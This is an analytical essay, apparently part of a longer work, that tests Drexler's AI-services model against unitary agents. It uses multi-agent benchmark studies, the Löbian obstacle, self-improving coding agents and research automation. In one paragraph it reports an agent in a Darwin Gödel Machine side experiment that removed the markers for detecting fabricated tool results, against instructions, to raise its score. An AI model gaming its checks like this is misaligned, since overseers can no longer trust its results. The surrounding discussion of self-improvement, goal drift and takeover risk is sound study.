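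Engineers could fix this fault without joint training by having each network pass on its probabilities instead of a yes or no. They would then have to anticipate everything worth passing on, a difficulty that end-to-end training avoids. But with separate networks, engineers can add a new type of sensor without retraining everything.

By its own account, Tesla replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city driving in 2024 with one network trained end to end. This made the software much more integrated, but a car with either kind of software is still a service. The change shows that end-to-end driving software is practical, but not that it is safer. Accident rates can't show which kind is safer, because companies that use different software also use different sensors and maps, and let their cars drive in different places.

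Routers give a composed system a clearer advantage. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, ChatGPT used a quick model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones, and a router to choose between them. Suppose the quick model costs 1 cent per question and the slow one 10 cents, and that a fifth of the questions are hard. A perfect router lowers the average cost to 2.8 cents, compared with 10 cents if the slow model answered everything. But routers make mistakes. If the slow model gets 90% of the hard questions right and the quick one 50%, a router that sends a quarter of the hard questions to the quick one lowers accuracy on them from 90% to 80%.

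The saving is real, but both models behind such a router are general. They differ in cost and thoroughness, and neither specialises in a subject such as chemistry or law. OpenAI also said at the launch that it planned to combine them in a single model. The router is therefore weak evidence for Drexler's division of labour by subject.

### Where specialised models still win

The better evidence for Drexler comes from jobs where speed or an unusual kind of data matters. *Orchestrating Intelligence* notes that in mid-2025 the strongest models for speech recognition had at most about 2 billion parameters, and those for robot control about 0.1 billion, while the strongest general models had hundreds of billions or more. It also mentions ether0, a 24-billion-parameter model that excels at chemistry tasks.

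A specialised model can be worth having if it is cheaper to run, even if it is no more accurate. If a general model translates a page for 1 cent and a specialised one does it equally well for 0.2 cents, a specialised model that costs $1 million to make pays for itself after 125 million pages. A large online shop might translate that many pages, but a law firm would do better to keep using the general model.

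Drexler now expects large models to specialise in coordinating others, so that generality "itself becomes a specialty". His example is Biomni, a research system from Stanford in which a language model uses 150 specialised biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. This is close to what he described in 2019, and training could not put the current contents of 59 databases into a model's weights. But most of Biomni's parts are ordinary tools and data, and the language model selects which of them to use. Someone who wanted an autonomous biologist could keep the same system and give the model a longer-term goal.

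In mathematics, the proof checker is an especially clear case of a part that ought to stay separate. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, the company's general model. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day Lean's community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

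People could trust the model's proof because the checker is a separate program that uses no machine learning and had no part in the model's training. If the checker were part of the model, a mistake in the model's mathematics might affect both the proof and the check. Drexler is right that separate parts are valuable here, but making an answer easier to trust is different from making the system easier to build. The checker would also be just as useful to a single agent.

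### One model in many roles

A company might use a single general model to translate its manuals, draft its contracts and plan its deliveries. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler describes today's AI as a pool of resources that people copy and configure for thousands of roles, "not a creature". His report of 2019 had already advised readers to look at what AI systems do and not at how they work inside. By that standard the company has three services. Each does a limited job and stops, the weights stay fixed throughout, and the copy that translates manuals has no information about the deliveries. (The copies would share any flaw in the model, however.)

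This supports Drexler's view as a description of how people use AI. But the test is rather easy to pass, because almost any model passes if people give it limited jobs, and we would see the same evidence if unitary agents were one small step away.

It counts against him on the difficulty of building an agent. If the company had used a hundred small models, each trained for one job, someone who wanted an agent would need a way to coordinate them or would have to train a general model first. One general model already combines the abilities, and the three services differ only in the instructions, documents and tools that each copy receives. The same person could give one copy all of the tools, a memory that carries over between jobs, and a goal without an end date. None of that requires training a new model, although the agent might still be bad at pursuing such a goal.

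## One agent or several on the same task

Someone who can give one copy of a general model all the tools can also divide the tools and the work among several copies. Researchers have tested many such teams against single agents. Nearly all the tests use existing models, so they measure the overhead of coordinating agents at run time, while Drexler's claim is about how hard an agent is to build. The tests still bear on his view that people have surprisingly little reason to want a unitary agent, because that depends partly on how well a team does the same work.

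### Five arrangements of the same models

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team made up of copies of itself with different instructions. In an independent team, the agents never communicate, and a final step combines their answers without comparing them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigns subtasks and checks the results. In a decentralised team, the agents debate until they agree. A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its agents can also message one another.

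One model was no longer available for the last two benchmarks, which left 260 configurations. All five arrangements had the same prompts, tools and limit on total steps, so each member of a team got fewer steps than an agent working alone.

The changes below are relative to the single agent's average score, so a rise from 34.9% to 63.1% counts as +80.8%.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
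|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (a junior analyst's work) | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding facts across websites) | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralised) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
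| PlanCraft (crafting objects in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

Over all benchmarks and teams, the average change was −0.3%, which means little when the results vary this much.

Kim and colleagues attribute the variation mainly to how well each task divides. In PlanCraft, a single agent took three turns to make a diorite wall: it looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team had one agent research the recipe, another check the inventory and a third do the crafting, but only the third agent's work was necessary. A question about a merger divides much better, because one agent can read the news, another can read company filings and a third can work out the effect on operations, and each can start without the others' results.

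Some of the gain in finance may also come from extra computation. The experiment matched reasoning budgets, but centralised teams had less than a third as many successes per token as single agents. The two had almost equal overall success rates, which implies that the teams used about three times as many tokens in total.

### The coordination tax

An agent working alone has everything it has read and done in one continuous text. Agents in a team have to condense what they know into messages, and the receiver doesn't see what the sender leaves out. Kim and colleagues call this loss a "coordination tax".

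Messages also use up steps. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, a centralised team 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3. For *n* agents, the researchers fitted the curve

turns = 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724

which predicts 157 turns for a team of ten. Turns therefore increase faster than the number of agents, though more slowly than the number of possible links between them. On a fixed budget, each agent soon has very little left for its own part of the task.

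Mistakes can spread through a team as well. By one measure, independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2 and centralised teams by only 4.4, because an orchestrator can catch a mistake before it reaches the final answer. These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, rather than how often teams fail. Independent teams failed on 63.0% of tasks and single agents on 53.4%, a ratio of about 1.2. Error amplification had no significant effect of its own on performance once the analysis included the other measures of coordination.

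Single agents failed to use information that had already been established at a rate of 15.8% to 25.2%, compared with 8.3% for centralised teams. This result fits poorly with the idea of a coordination tax. Having everything in one text evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will use it, and an orchestrator can help by restating the important facts.

### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues also fitted a regression to predict performance. Let *p* be the single agent's score and *x* the logarithm of one plus the number of agents, both measured in standard deviations from their averages. The terms that set the threshold are

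0.040*x* − 0.236*px*

Adding agents raises the total only while *p* is below 0.040/0.236, or about 0.17, which corresponds to a score of about 45%. If a single agent already scores higher than that, adding more usually makes the result worse.

The threshold is very uncertain, because the plausible range for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155. Workbench is an exception to the rule, since decentralised teams improved on single agents that scored 62.9%. The rule made correct predictions for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, though each configuration there attempted only 20 tasks. The 2026 journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, calls it "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

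The rule is partly arithmetic, because a team can gain at most three points over a single agent that scores 97%. The strongest models in the study included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models solve nearly all of SWE-bench Verified alone. Teams could still be useful on tasks that these newer models usually fail.

The full regression accounts for about 37% of the variation in results it was not fitted to (a cross-validated R² of 0.373). A simpler version that uses only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents accounts for 36%, so the detailed measures of coordination add very little. The regression is better at ranking the five arrangements, and it identified the best one in 87% of held-out cases, but it predicts scores poorly on a benchmark it was not fitted to.

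### Equal budgets for thinking

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, held the number of thinking tokens equal and gave a theoretical reason to expect the single agent to win. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything the single agent can see, and *M* the messages a team writes on the basis of *C*. If I(*Y*; *C*) is the amount of information that *C* carries about *Y*, then

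I(*Y*; *C*) ≥ I(*Y*; *M*)

An agent that has *C* could write the team's messages itself and answer as their recipient would, so its best possible answer is at least as good as the team's. This holds if the agent makes perfect use of *C* and the team learns nothing from anywhere else.

Tran and Kiela compared single agents with teams on questions that require a chain of facts, such as where the composer of a film's music was born. With 1,000 thinking tokens, single agents scored 41.8% on average, while the five kinds of team scored between 33.3% and 38.8%. With 10,000 tokens, single agents averaged 42.6% and the best team nearly matched them at 42.3%. Teams did better than single agents at 100 tokens, but that is too few for any useful reasoning.

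The researchers also replaced some of the tokens in the models' input text with random ones. With 30% replaced, the single agent still did better than a team that worked through the question in steps, but with 70% replaced, the team did better. This supports the idea that teams help when one agent can't make good use of all the information it is given.

Many other studies compare a team of agents with a single answer from a single model, which is unfair because five agents make at least five attempts. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reanalysed nine studies to account for this. In one, by Choi and colleagues, a model answered 67.0% of questions correctly in one attempt, and five copies that debated answered 71.5% correctly. But a majority vote over five separate attempts answered 74.7% correctly, so the debate seemed to help only because the single model had been given one attempt.

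Across the studies with a fairer comparison, teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average and did not score higher in 74% of cases. The average deficit was only 1.2 points where researchers had explicitly matched some resource. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, and the nine include the work of Tran and Kiela and of Kim and colleagues, so these results are not independent confirmation. Running an agent five times and taking a vote is also not quite the same as using a single agent, though the copies have nothing to coordinate.

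Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists three conditions under which communication can help: the agents have different information, they can use an outside check such as software tests, or they are different models that make different mistakes. Meeting one of these conditions is not always enough. In one test, a small open model chose among four candidates and was right 92.5% of the time when it had all the evidence in one prompt. When five copies of the model each held part of the evidence and debated, they were right 18.2% of the time, which is worse than guessing. In 94% of cases, at least one agent left out something that only it knew.

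Splitting a task can also work very well. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) cites a system that completed a million-step task without an error by breaking it into single steps. An agent that made an average of one uncorrected mistake per million steps would have a 37% chance of doing that. If a model makes more mistakes as its context grows, the benefit of giving each step a fresh, very short context can outweigh the drawbacks of handing over the work.

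### Turning a team back into one agent

If the agents in a team are copies of the same model, one copy might be able to fill every role. Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, calls this "compiling" the team. Each agent's role becomes a skill, with a short description, instructions and sometimes a tool. In a team for school mathematics problems, for example, one agent broke down the problem, another solved it and a third checked the answer. The compiled agent did all three steps in a single call to the model.

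The single agent used 54% fewer tokens than the group of agents and took half as long, averaged over three benchmarks. Accuracy fell from 94% to 92% in mathematics and rose from 84% to 88% on questions that needed several facts. It stayed at 100% in programming, although that test checked only whether the code was valid Python. Much of the saving came from not sending the same task description and intermediate results to one agent after another.

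By Li's definition, a team can be compiled exactly into a single agent only if its agents can take turns without losing information, share one history and use the same model. Debates between opponents and independent attempts followed by a vote don't qualify, because one agent writing both sides or all the attempts can see what it wrote earlier.

The compiled agent can also end up with too many skills to choose from. Li gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini between 5 and 200 invented skills and asked them to pick the right one for each task. With up to 20 skills they were right more than 90% of the time, but with 200 they were right only about 20% of the time. For a library of *N* skills, the results roughly follow

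accuracy = α / (1 + (*N*/κ)^γ)

where α is the accuracy with few skills, γ is how sharply it falls, and κ is the number of skills at which it has halved, about 92 for GPT-4o-mini and 84 for GPT-4o.

Similar skills caused many of the errors. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o both chose perfectly among 20 distinct skills, but accuracy fell by 18 to 30 percentage points in a library of the same size where each skill had a similar counterpart, such as "calculate sum" and "compute average". In large libraries, choosing a group first and then a skill within it raised accuracy from about 45% to about 84% for GPT-4o-mini, and from 63% to 72% for GPT-4o. Both models are old and the skills were artificial, so the limit for current models may be much higher.

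Li suggests that a team with specialised routers may beat a single agent once the library of skills is large. That is plausible, but Drexler's model also requires choosing among thousands of services, many of them nearly alike. He proposed narrowing that choice by searching for near neighbours, and a single agent could search its skills in the same way.

### How many agents to use

In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had teams of 1 to 32 agents build web applications such as an online shop and a library catalogue. On most tasks, token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents, but total token use rose with every increase in team size. If one agent used 10,000 tokens and eight used 6,000 each, use per agent would fall by 40% while the total rose from 10,000 to 48,000. This part of the study measured only token use, not how well the applications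 worked.

Wu and colleagues then designed a team with specialised roles and a central coordinator, based on a proposal by Brooks, and compared it with Claude Code on five applications. The team completed 85.7% of the required functions and Claude Code 82.0%, a small difference for a test of only five applications. Both used nearly the same number of tokens, but the team took about a third longer on average, mostly because of one application.

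Teams look better when researchers let them use more resources. In *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Sander, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5-mini on Terminal-Bench without equalising resources across team sizes. One agent solved 29.6% of the tasks, three solved 34.1%, and five solved 34.8%, but seven solved only 31.5%, in large part because they ran out of time. The weaker GPT-5-nano solved around 10% whatever the team size, so extra agents did not make up for a weaker model. Kim and colleagues had earlier matched the number of steps on the same benchmark and found that centralised teams did much worse than single agents.

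How finely people divide the work also matters. In *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, Santos (2026) split five steps of a tax decision among different numbers of workers. One worker doing all five steps was right 72% of the time, five workers doing one step each were right 77% of the time, and two arrangements in between both reached 83%. A separate single agent with the same token budget scored 6.5 points below one of the middle arrangements, but with only 40 cases, the difference may be due to chance. Inserting one false but correctly formatted record did the most harm to the most finely divided teams.

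Teams of agents clearly do better on some tasks, such as financial analysis, but this doesn't count against a unitary agent. A unitary agent could start copies of itself, as Claude Code already can, and merge their results. Whether the copies count as services or as parts of one agent depends on who set the goal and when the work ends.

### Teams that train together

Most of these teams consist of models that nobody trained to work together, and capable models do not always cooperate well. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) describes two models that did worse together than one did alone. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight models that were told to maximise their group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Several capable models withheld information even though they gained nothing by doing so,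 and a small reward for sharing largely fixed this.

Joint training could remove some of these drawbacks, but developers then have to decide which agents deserve credit. If a main agent with four helpers finds the right answer, a shared reward also reinforces the behaviour of a helper whose report was wrong. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) reports this problem in a team of agents that searches the web. Training with shared credit made the team less accurate. When helpers were instead rewarded for useful reports, accuracy rose to 73.5%, 2.5 points higher than with shared credit, and the longest chain of steps was 39.5% shorter than before training.

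Shared credit can still work in some settings. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes earlier agents that played hide-and-seek for a team reward and learned to divide the labour. Its own method trains all the agents on one collective reward and lets them develop their roles.

These studies come closer than the others to measuring how hard each system is to build, because they can compare training a team with training one agent. *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (2026) found that training a single agent with reinforcement learning worked as well as, or better than, jointly training a voting team or an orchestrator with workers. Only one kind of team did better than the single agent. In it, one model produced answers and the other learned when to ask for another attempt, and the pair did better only if the two models had separate weights.

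That is mild evidence against Drexler's claim that putting everything inside one agent adds work. It is mild because both options start from a finished general model, which accounts for most of the cost, and because the agents train on bounded tasks rather than long-term goals. By Shah's test, a jointly trained team has also moved some way towards Drexler's agent.

Developers can also use a team of models to train a single model. In *The Single-Multi Evolution Loop for Self-Improving* (2026), several models work together, and each then learns from their joint answers. Each model keeps some of the benefit of collaboration when it runs alone, and when the retrained models work together again, they do 14.9% better on average than the original team. A developer who wanted a single agent could likewise use services to produce its training examples.

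## Whether a general AI has to modify itself

The classic version of Drexler's unitary agent rewrites itself, and he counts this among the reasons it is harder to build than a system of AI services. How much this difficulty matters depends on whether AI has to modify itself to be general and improve quickly. Developers can use AI to improve AI without any model rewriting itself, for example by using several models to train a better one.

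### Three things called self-improvement

A running system can change its own code, weights or goals. A coding agent would do this if it replaced a search tool it found too slow halfway through a job. A system can also build a separate successor that takes over when it is ready, while the original stays unchanged. Or a laboratory can automate its research, with one AI tool writing training code, another choosing data and another laying out chips, so that their combined work produces the next generation of models.

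Any of these could in principle lead to what the statistician I. J. Good called an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s, in which machines design ever better machines. Suppose a laboratory takes a year to develop its first new generation of research tools, and each generation lets it work 20% faster than the last. The generations then take 1 year, 0.83 years, 0.69 years and so on, and however many there are, the total never exceeds

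1 + 1/1.2 + 1/1.2² + … = 6 years

No tool in this example edits itself. The sum assumes that improvements don't get harder to find, which is optimistic. If each generation takes 20% more work than the last, the extra work cancels the speedup, and new generations keep arriving once a year.

### Drexler's case for leaving self-modification out

Drexler argues that research automation is the most direct route to fast progress. AI research consists of loosely connected tasks, such as designing training algorithms, building benchmarks and searching for network designs, and none of them needs an AI that can do everything. In his view, such research might produce a self-transforming agent but does not need one.

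He also argues from the order in which abilities appear. In the usual story of runaway AI, a system first becomes very good at improving AI and then uses that skill to become good at everything else, including seizing control. At the earlier stage, developers have a system that is excellent at AI development and not yet dangerous. They could use it on their ordinary projects immediately. They could instead isolate it and let it improve itself, but they would then lose the chance to test and replace its parts. He seems right about what developers could do, though this would help them little if the earlier stage lasted only a week.

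A general AI doesn't necessarily have to modify itself in order to learn. Drexler separates learning from competence. A brilliant scientist who lost the ability to form new memories would still be brilliant, and a company can release a fixed version of its software and train the upgrade separately. Today's agents can even learn without retraining, since a model with fixed weights can learn how an unfamiliar program works by reading the files and keeping notes. This flexibility also creates a safety risk. Shah pointed out that a trained system with access to an external memory might carry out planning that its training never shaped directly, so its behaviour could change even while its weights stay fixed.

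But if nobody needs self-modification, someone who wants an agent doesn't need it either. They can give a fixed model a long-term goal and the freedom to act, and install a better model whenever one comes out. Self-modification makes Drexler's agent harder to build because he made it part of the definition. An agent that its owner upgrades avoids this difficulty, so Drexler's own case for research automation removes one reason to think agents are hard to build.

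### An agent that acts only on proofs

Self-modification is hard to do safely, at least in theory. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described one difficulty, which they called the Löbian obstacle. It arises for an especially cautious agent that acts only after proving that the action is safe.

Let T be the agent's axioms, and let □φ mean "T proves φ". The agent takes an action *b* only if it has proved S(*b*), the statement that *b* is safe. It is considering a faster successor that uses the same axioms and follows the same rule.

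1. The agent can't check the successor's actions one by one, because it can't foresee them all. (If it could, the successor would hardly be worth building.) It needs a general proof.
2. From the successor's code, the agent can prove that the successor will do *b* only if □S(*b*).
3. To conclude that *b* is safe, it also needs □S(*b*) → S(*b*), which says that if T proves *b* safe, then *b* is safe.
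4. According to a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ. T can therefore vouch for its proofs of φ only when it can already prove φ itself.
5. If T vouched for all its proofs, it would have to vouch for proofs of "0 = 1". By Löb's theorem it would then prove that 0 = 1, and its proofs would be worthless.

Therefore, although the agent relies on T every time it acts, it can't give general approval to a successor that reasons exactly as it does, even if nothing is wrong with the successor.

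Löb's theorem looks suspicious at first, but the proof is short. T can construct a sentence ψ that amounts to "if T proves this sentence, then φ":

ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ)

Suppose T proves ψ. Then it proves □ψ → φ, and since it can also verify its own proof of ψ, it proves □ψ, and therefore φ. This reasoning can be formalized in T, so T proves □ψ → □φ. If T also proves □φ → φ, the two together give □ψ → φ. This is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ. It therefore proves □ψ, and φ follows.

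The agent could approve a successor with weaker axioms, because a strong system can prove a weaker one reliable. That successor would then need a still weaker successor. If the first agent's axioms can prove a chain of 99 weaker systems reliable, only 99 replacements are possible.

*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* proposes a way round this in a toy game, in which a program X should always accept chocolate and must decide which programs to accept as its successor. X accepts a program Y if T proves that Y can't lose in fewer steps than X. X can't lose in one step because it always takes the chocolate, so Y can't either, which means X can't lose in two steps, and so on. Under this rule X can accept a copy of itself. A more obvious rule, accepting Y if T proves that Y wins whenever X does, fails because X is no longer a winner if it accepts a loser. The condition then holds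 trivially, and by Löb's theorem X ends up accepting every loser. The argument for the first rule still assumes from outside that T's proofs are sound, and real goals are much messier than the one in this game.

Trained networks avoid the obstacle because they don't need proofs before they act. A coding agent edits a file because the edit seems likely to help. Löb's theorem also has a version for reasoners with limited memory and time, so limited computing power alone would not avoid the obstacle. The obstacle rules out one kind of certainty about self-modification, but it doesn't stop builders who never wanted that certainty.

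### Keeping the same goals

An agent with a long-term goal has a reason to keep it, because a version of itself with another goal would work towards something else. Whether it can do so depends on how the goal is represented. In the expected-utility model, the goal is a function that a designer can copy unchanged into the next version. In a trained network, whatever serves as a goal is stored in the same weights as the agent's knowledge and skills, so a change that improves its knowledge of chemistry might also change its goal.

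Small risks add up over many changes. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 changes, each with the same independent chance of altering its goal, and never corrects a mistake. For a 99% chance of ending with the goal it started with, it needs

0.99^(1/1000) ≈ 0.99999

per change, or about one failure in 100,000. Showing that by testing alone, with 95% confidence, would take roughly 300,000 trials without a failure.

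A company that trains a new model every few months can't meet that standard either. But the company still has the old model while people test the new one, and it can decide not to release the new one. An agent that overwrites itself has a similar safeguard only if it has kept a copy of its earlier version and something other than the altered agent decides whether to restore that copy.

### Agents that edit their own code

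In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the "Gödel machine", a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including its proof searcher, once it has proved that the rewrite is beneficial. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) notes that such a proof doesn't show that the new version can solve problems that need more resources than it has. In practice, nobody can prove the benefit of most useful changes. A better search tool, for instance, may help one model and hinder another.

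In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proofs with tests. They started with one coding agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a command line and a file editor. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. That agent studied the records of its failures, proposed a new feature and wrote it into a copy of its code. The system tested the new agent on 10 problems, then on more if it did well, and kept it if it could still edit code.

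Some of the improvements were fairly ordinary, such as viewing part of a file instead of all of it, attempting a problem several times, and having another call to the model pick the best attempt. In one baseline, the original agent made all the modifications, and progress soon tapered off. In the other, the system kept only the latest version, and one bad change made later ones harder.

The agents could change their tools, instructions and workflow, but not the model, the tests or the way the system chose parents. Zhang and colleagues left retraining the model for later because of the expense. The system builds successors rather than modifying itself, since the parent survives unchanged in the archive. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two systems that come closer to true self-modification. Gödel Agent changes its own program while running, and Live-SWE-agent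 changes its tools during a job.

The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent better at coding will also be better at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2026) that this is not always true, so their system also judges an agent by how well its descendants score. An agent that scores 40% but whose descendants reach 55% would be a better parent than one that scores 45% but whose descendants stall at 46%.

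The assumption makes even less sense outside coding, since an agent that gets better at poetry has not obviously become better at programming. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put the part that does the task and the part that proposes changes into one program, and let the system edit both. The model, the tests and, in the main experiments, the method for choosing parent agents stayed fixed.

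| Task | System | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (a subset) | Darwin Gödel Machine | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot (coding in several languages) | Darwin Gödel Machine | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot | Hyperagents | 8.4% | 26.7% |
| Predicting whether a conference accepts a paper | Hyperagents | 0% | 71.0% |
| Designing rewards to train a simulated robot | Hyperagents | 0.060 | 0.372 |

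The first agent scored zero in paper review because it didn't give its answers in the required format, so part of the later gain came from learning the format. A human-designed reviewing agent scored 63.0%. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine adapted by hand to each task scored 59.0% on papers and 0.348 on robots, and the difference from Hyperagents was not statistically significant. Still, Hyperagents reached its scores without anyone adapting it by hand.

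Its most interesting result is that the ability to improve carried over to a new task, grading olympiad mathematics. The original change-making part produced almost no progress on this task in 50 rounds, but change-making parts that had developed on tasks involving papers and robots did much better. They had acquired general methods, such as keeping a memory between rounds and tracking which changes had worked. Zhang and colleagues caution that the results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

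A better model can improve an agent as much as self-editing does. The Darwin Gödel Machine took about two weeks to reach 50% on its subset of SWE-bench Verified. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent it had found scored 59.5% and the starting agent 19.0%, so the edits certainly helped. But Claude Sonnet 4 solved 65% of the full benchmark using mini-SWE-agent, a hundred-line program that had never edited itself. The comparison is rough because the problem sets differ, but it fits Drexler's view that improvement can come from outside the agent.

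The experiments also produced an example of the goal problem. Sakana AI, which helped develop the Darwin Gödel Machine, described a side experiment meant to stop agents from making up results for tools they had not run. One agent raised its score by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect made-up results, though they had told it not to. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a test misses something people care about, repeated self-improvement could make the problem worse with each generation.

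### AI research in the laboratories

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) is an example of research automation that does not modify itself. A person supplies a program and an automatic way to score it. Language models propose changes to it, the system tests them, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes.

Even so, AlphaEvolve has slightly sped up the training of its own future components. Google's Gemini models write its proposals, and it found a way to make one of the calculations used in training them 23% faster, which cut their training time by 1%. That is too small a gain to cause an intelligence explosion, but it is the feedback loop Drexler described, and it didn't require an agent with long-term goals.

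Some later systems also improve only one part of the process. Dream-RSI (2026) replays records of past discoveries to improve its exploration strategy, while the coding agent that carries out the strategy stays the same.

The leading companies want to automate far more of their research. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it aimed to build a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. *Hyperagents*, a paper by Meta researchers, suggests that self-improving AI could let science progress faster than the human pace. Models can already do much of the necessary work, since the week-long tasks that METR tested in November 2026 were relevant to AI research, though the models were much less useful when METR asked them to design new tests of AI ability. When a company uses a model to write the code that trains the next one, it is automating research rather than having the model modify itself, because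 the model's own weights stay the same and the company decides what to train.

As research automation advances, however, it may turn into AI building its own successor. Drexler imagined many specialised tools, each doing one part of the research. If a single general model instead writes the code, chooses the data, runs the experiments and reads the results, it comes close to building its own replacement. Drexler could still call the copies of that model services, because each does a separate job that ends and people set the overall aim. But little besides that human-set aim would then distinguish them from an agent that improves itself.

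### Whether agents offer "compelling value"

In Section 12 of his report, "AGI agents offer no compelling value", Drexler argues that people value AI for what it does, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or caring for a patient. No single job needs every ability, and a service that develops new services can meet new demands. He concludes that military and economic competition reward better services, and that people would build an agent with goals of its own mostly out of curiosity and to fulfil an old dream.

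The writer Gwern Branwen argues nearly the opposite in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Gwern uses "tool" in Karnofsky's sense, for an AI that leaves every action to people. He expects agents to be more intelligent than tools and to outcompete them economically.

The economic argument uses Amdahl's law. If people account for a share *h* of the time a process takes, automating everything else can make it at most 1/*h* times as fast. For example, a trading program that spends half its time waiting for a supervisor can at most double its speed. Customers also tend to want results rather than advice. Someone who asks for directions would usually rather get there without driving.

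The less familiar argument, about intelligence, is that a system can learn more from the same effort if it chooses what to look at, how long to compute, which examples to learn from and which experiments to try. Suppose 1,000 photographs run from darkest to lightest, and a program must find the point at which people stop calling them "night". If it requests a label for the middle photograph, then for the middle of the remaining half, and so on, it needs about ten labels. If the photographs were chosen at random, it would need labels for nearly all of them. On problems like this, choosing the examples reduces the number needed to reach an error of ε from about 1/ε to about log(1/ε).

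AlphaGo shows the same advantage on a larger scale. It reached professional level by predicting the moves in records of human games, but it became superhuman only by playing against itself, which let it explore positions no person had recorded.

Gwern also gives a proof, which the essay calls trivial, that with enough data the best agent does at least as well as the best tool, because an agent can always choose not to act. Gwern acknowledges that this means the two could do equally well. The proof also leaves out the difficulty of building and training each system, and Gwern concedes that systems with more choices are harder to implement and can need much more computing to train, which is a point in Drexler's favour.

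Most of Gwern's examples are also compatible with services. A translator that chooses to look again at a difficult word is still doing a bounded job, as is a program that chooses to ask for more photographs of cats. The essay is a strong argument against Karnofsky's tool AI but a much weaker one against Drexler's services, which can act, plan and choose their own data. Amdahl's law also doesn't favour a unitary agent over services that run without supervision. Drexler expects basic research to need little human intervention, because a better training algorithm has no effect on the world until someone uses it.

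Ngo argues more directly against services. He argues that an agent with long-term goals would pursue self-improvement harder than services would, because becoming more capable helps with almost any such goal. Services improve only as far as people tell them to, and people are cautious and slow. He also doubts that a collection of narrow modules is close to the best design for a self-improving system.

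In Shah's account of Drexler's model, separate services can supply the same improvements, because the research services also improve themselves through what they produce. Shah replied to Ngo that people are not especially cautious about AI development now because they are confident it isn't dangerous, and that they could be just as relaxed about services. He conceded that Ngo's point still made him expect agents to improve themselves faster, though he did not think the effect was huge. He saw no strong arguments either way about which design is best.

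Competition between companies could supply much of the drive to improve that services lack, and a company with many chips may improve its AI faster than a determined agent with only a few could improve itself. Ngo's point also gives ordinary customers no reason to buy an agent. A hospital that wants its X-rays read gains nothing from a system that seeks more computing power for itself. Such a system could appeal to the hurried builder in Dai's example, who wants to overtake everyone else and would welcome an AI that keeps improving without being told to.

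## Whether one agent is harder to align than many services

Dai's hurried builder doesn't care whether the agent is aligned. Most developers would care, and in section 13 of his report Drexler argues that they would find one agent harder to align than many services.

### "All (and only) useful tasks"

Drexler writes that alignment gets harder when one agent's goals "must motivate all (and only) useful tasks". A unitary agent acts on its own goals, so those goals have to lead it to do every task people want done and nothing they would object to.

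Suppose a hospital gives one agent the goal of keeping patients healthy. The agent would read X-rays and order bandages, as intended. But it would also have a reason to stop people smoking by any method that works, and no reason to let a dying patient go home, even if the patient badly wants to. The designers can add comfort and freedom to the goal, but then they have to decide how much health a given amount of freedom is worth in every situation the agent will meet. The developers of an X-ray service don't have to weigh these values against each other. They want readings that match what surgeons later find, and a slightly wrong target would lead to some bad readings.

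Drexler adds that writing everyone's aims into one utility function doesn't remove any of the ordinary work, such as making sure that X-ray readings are good.

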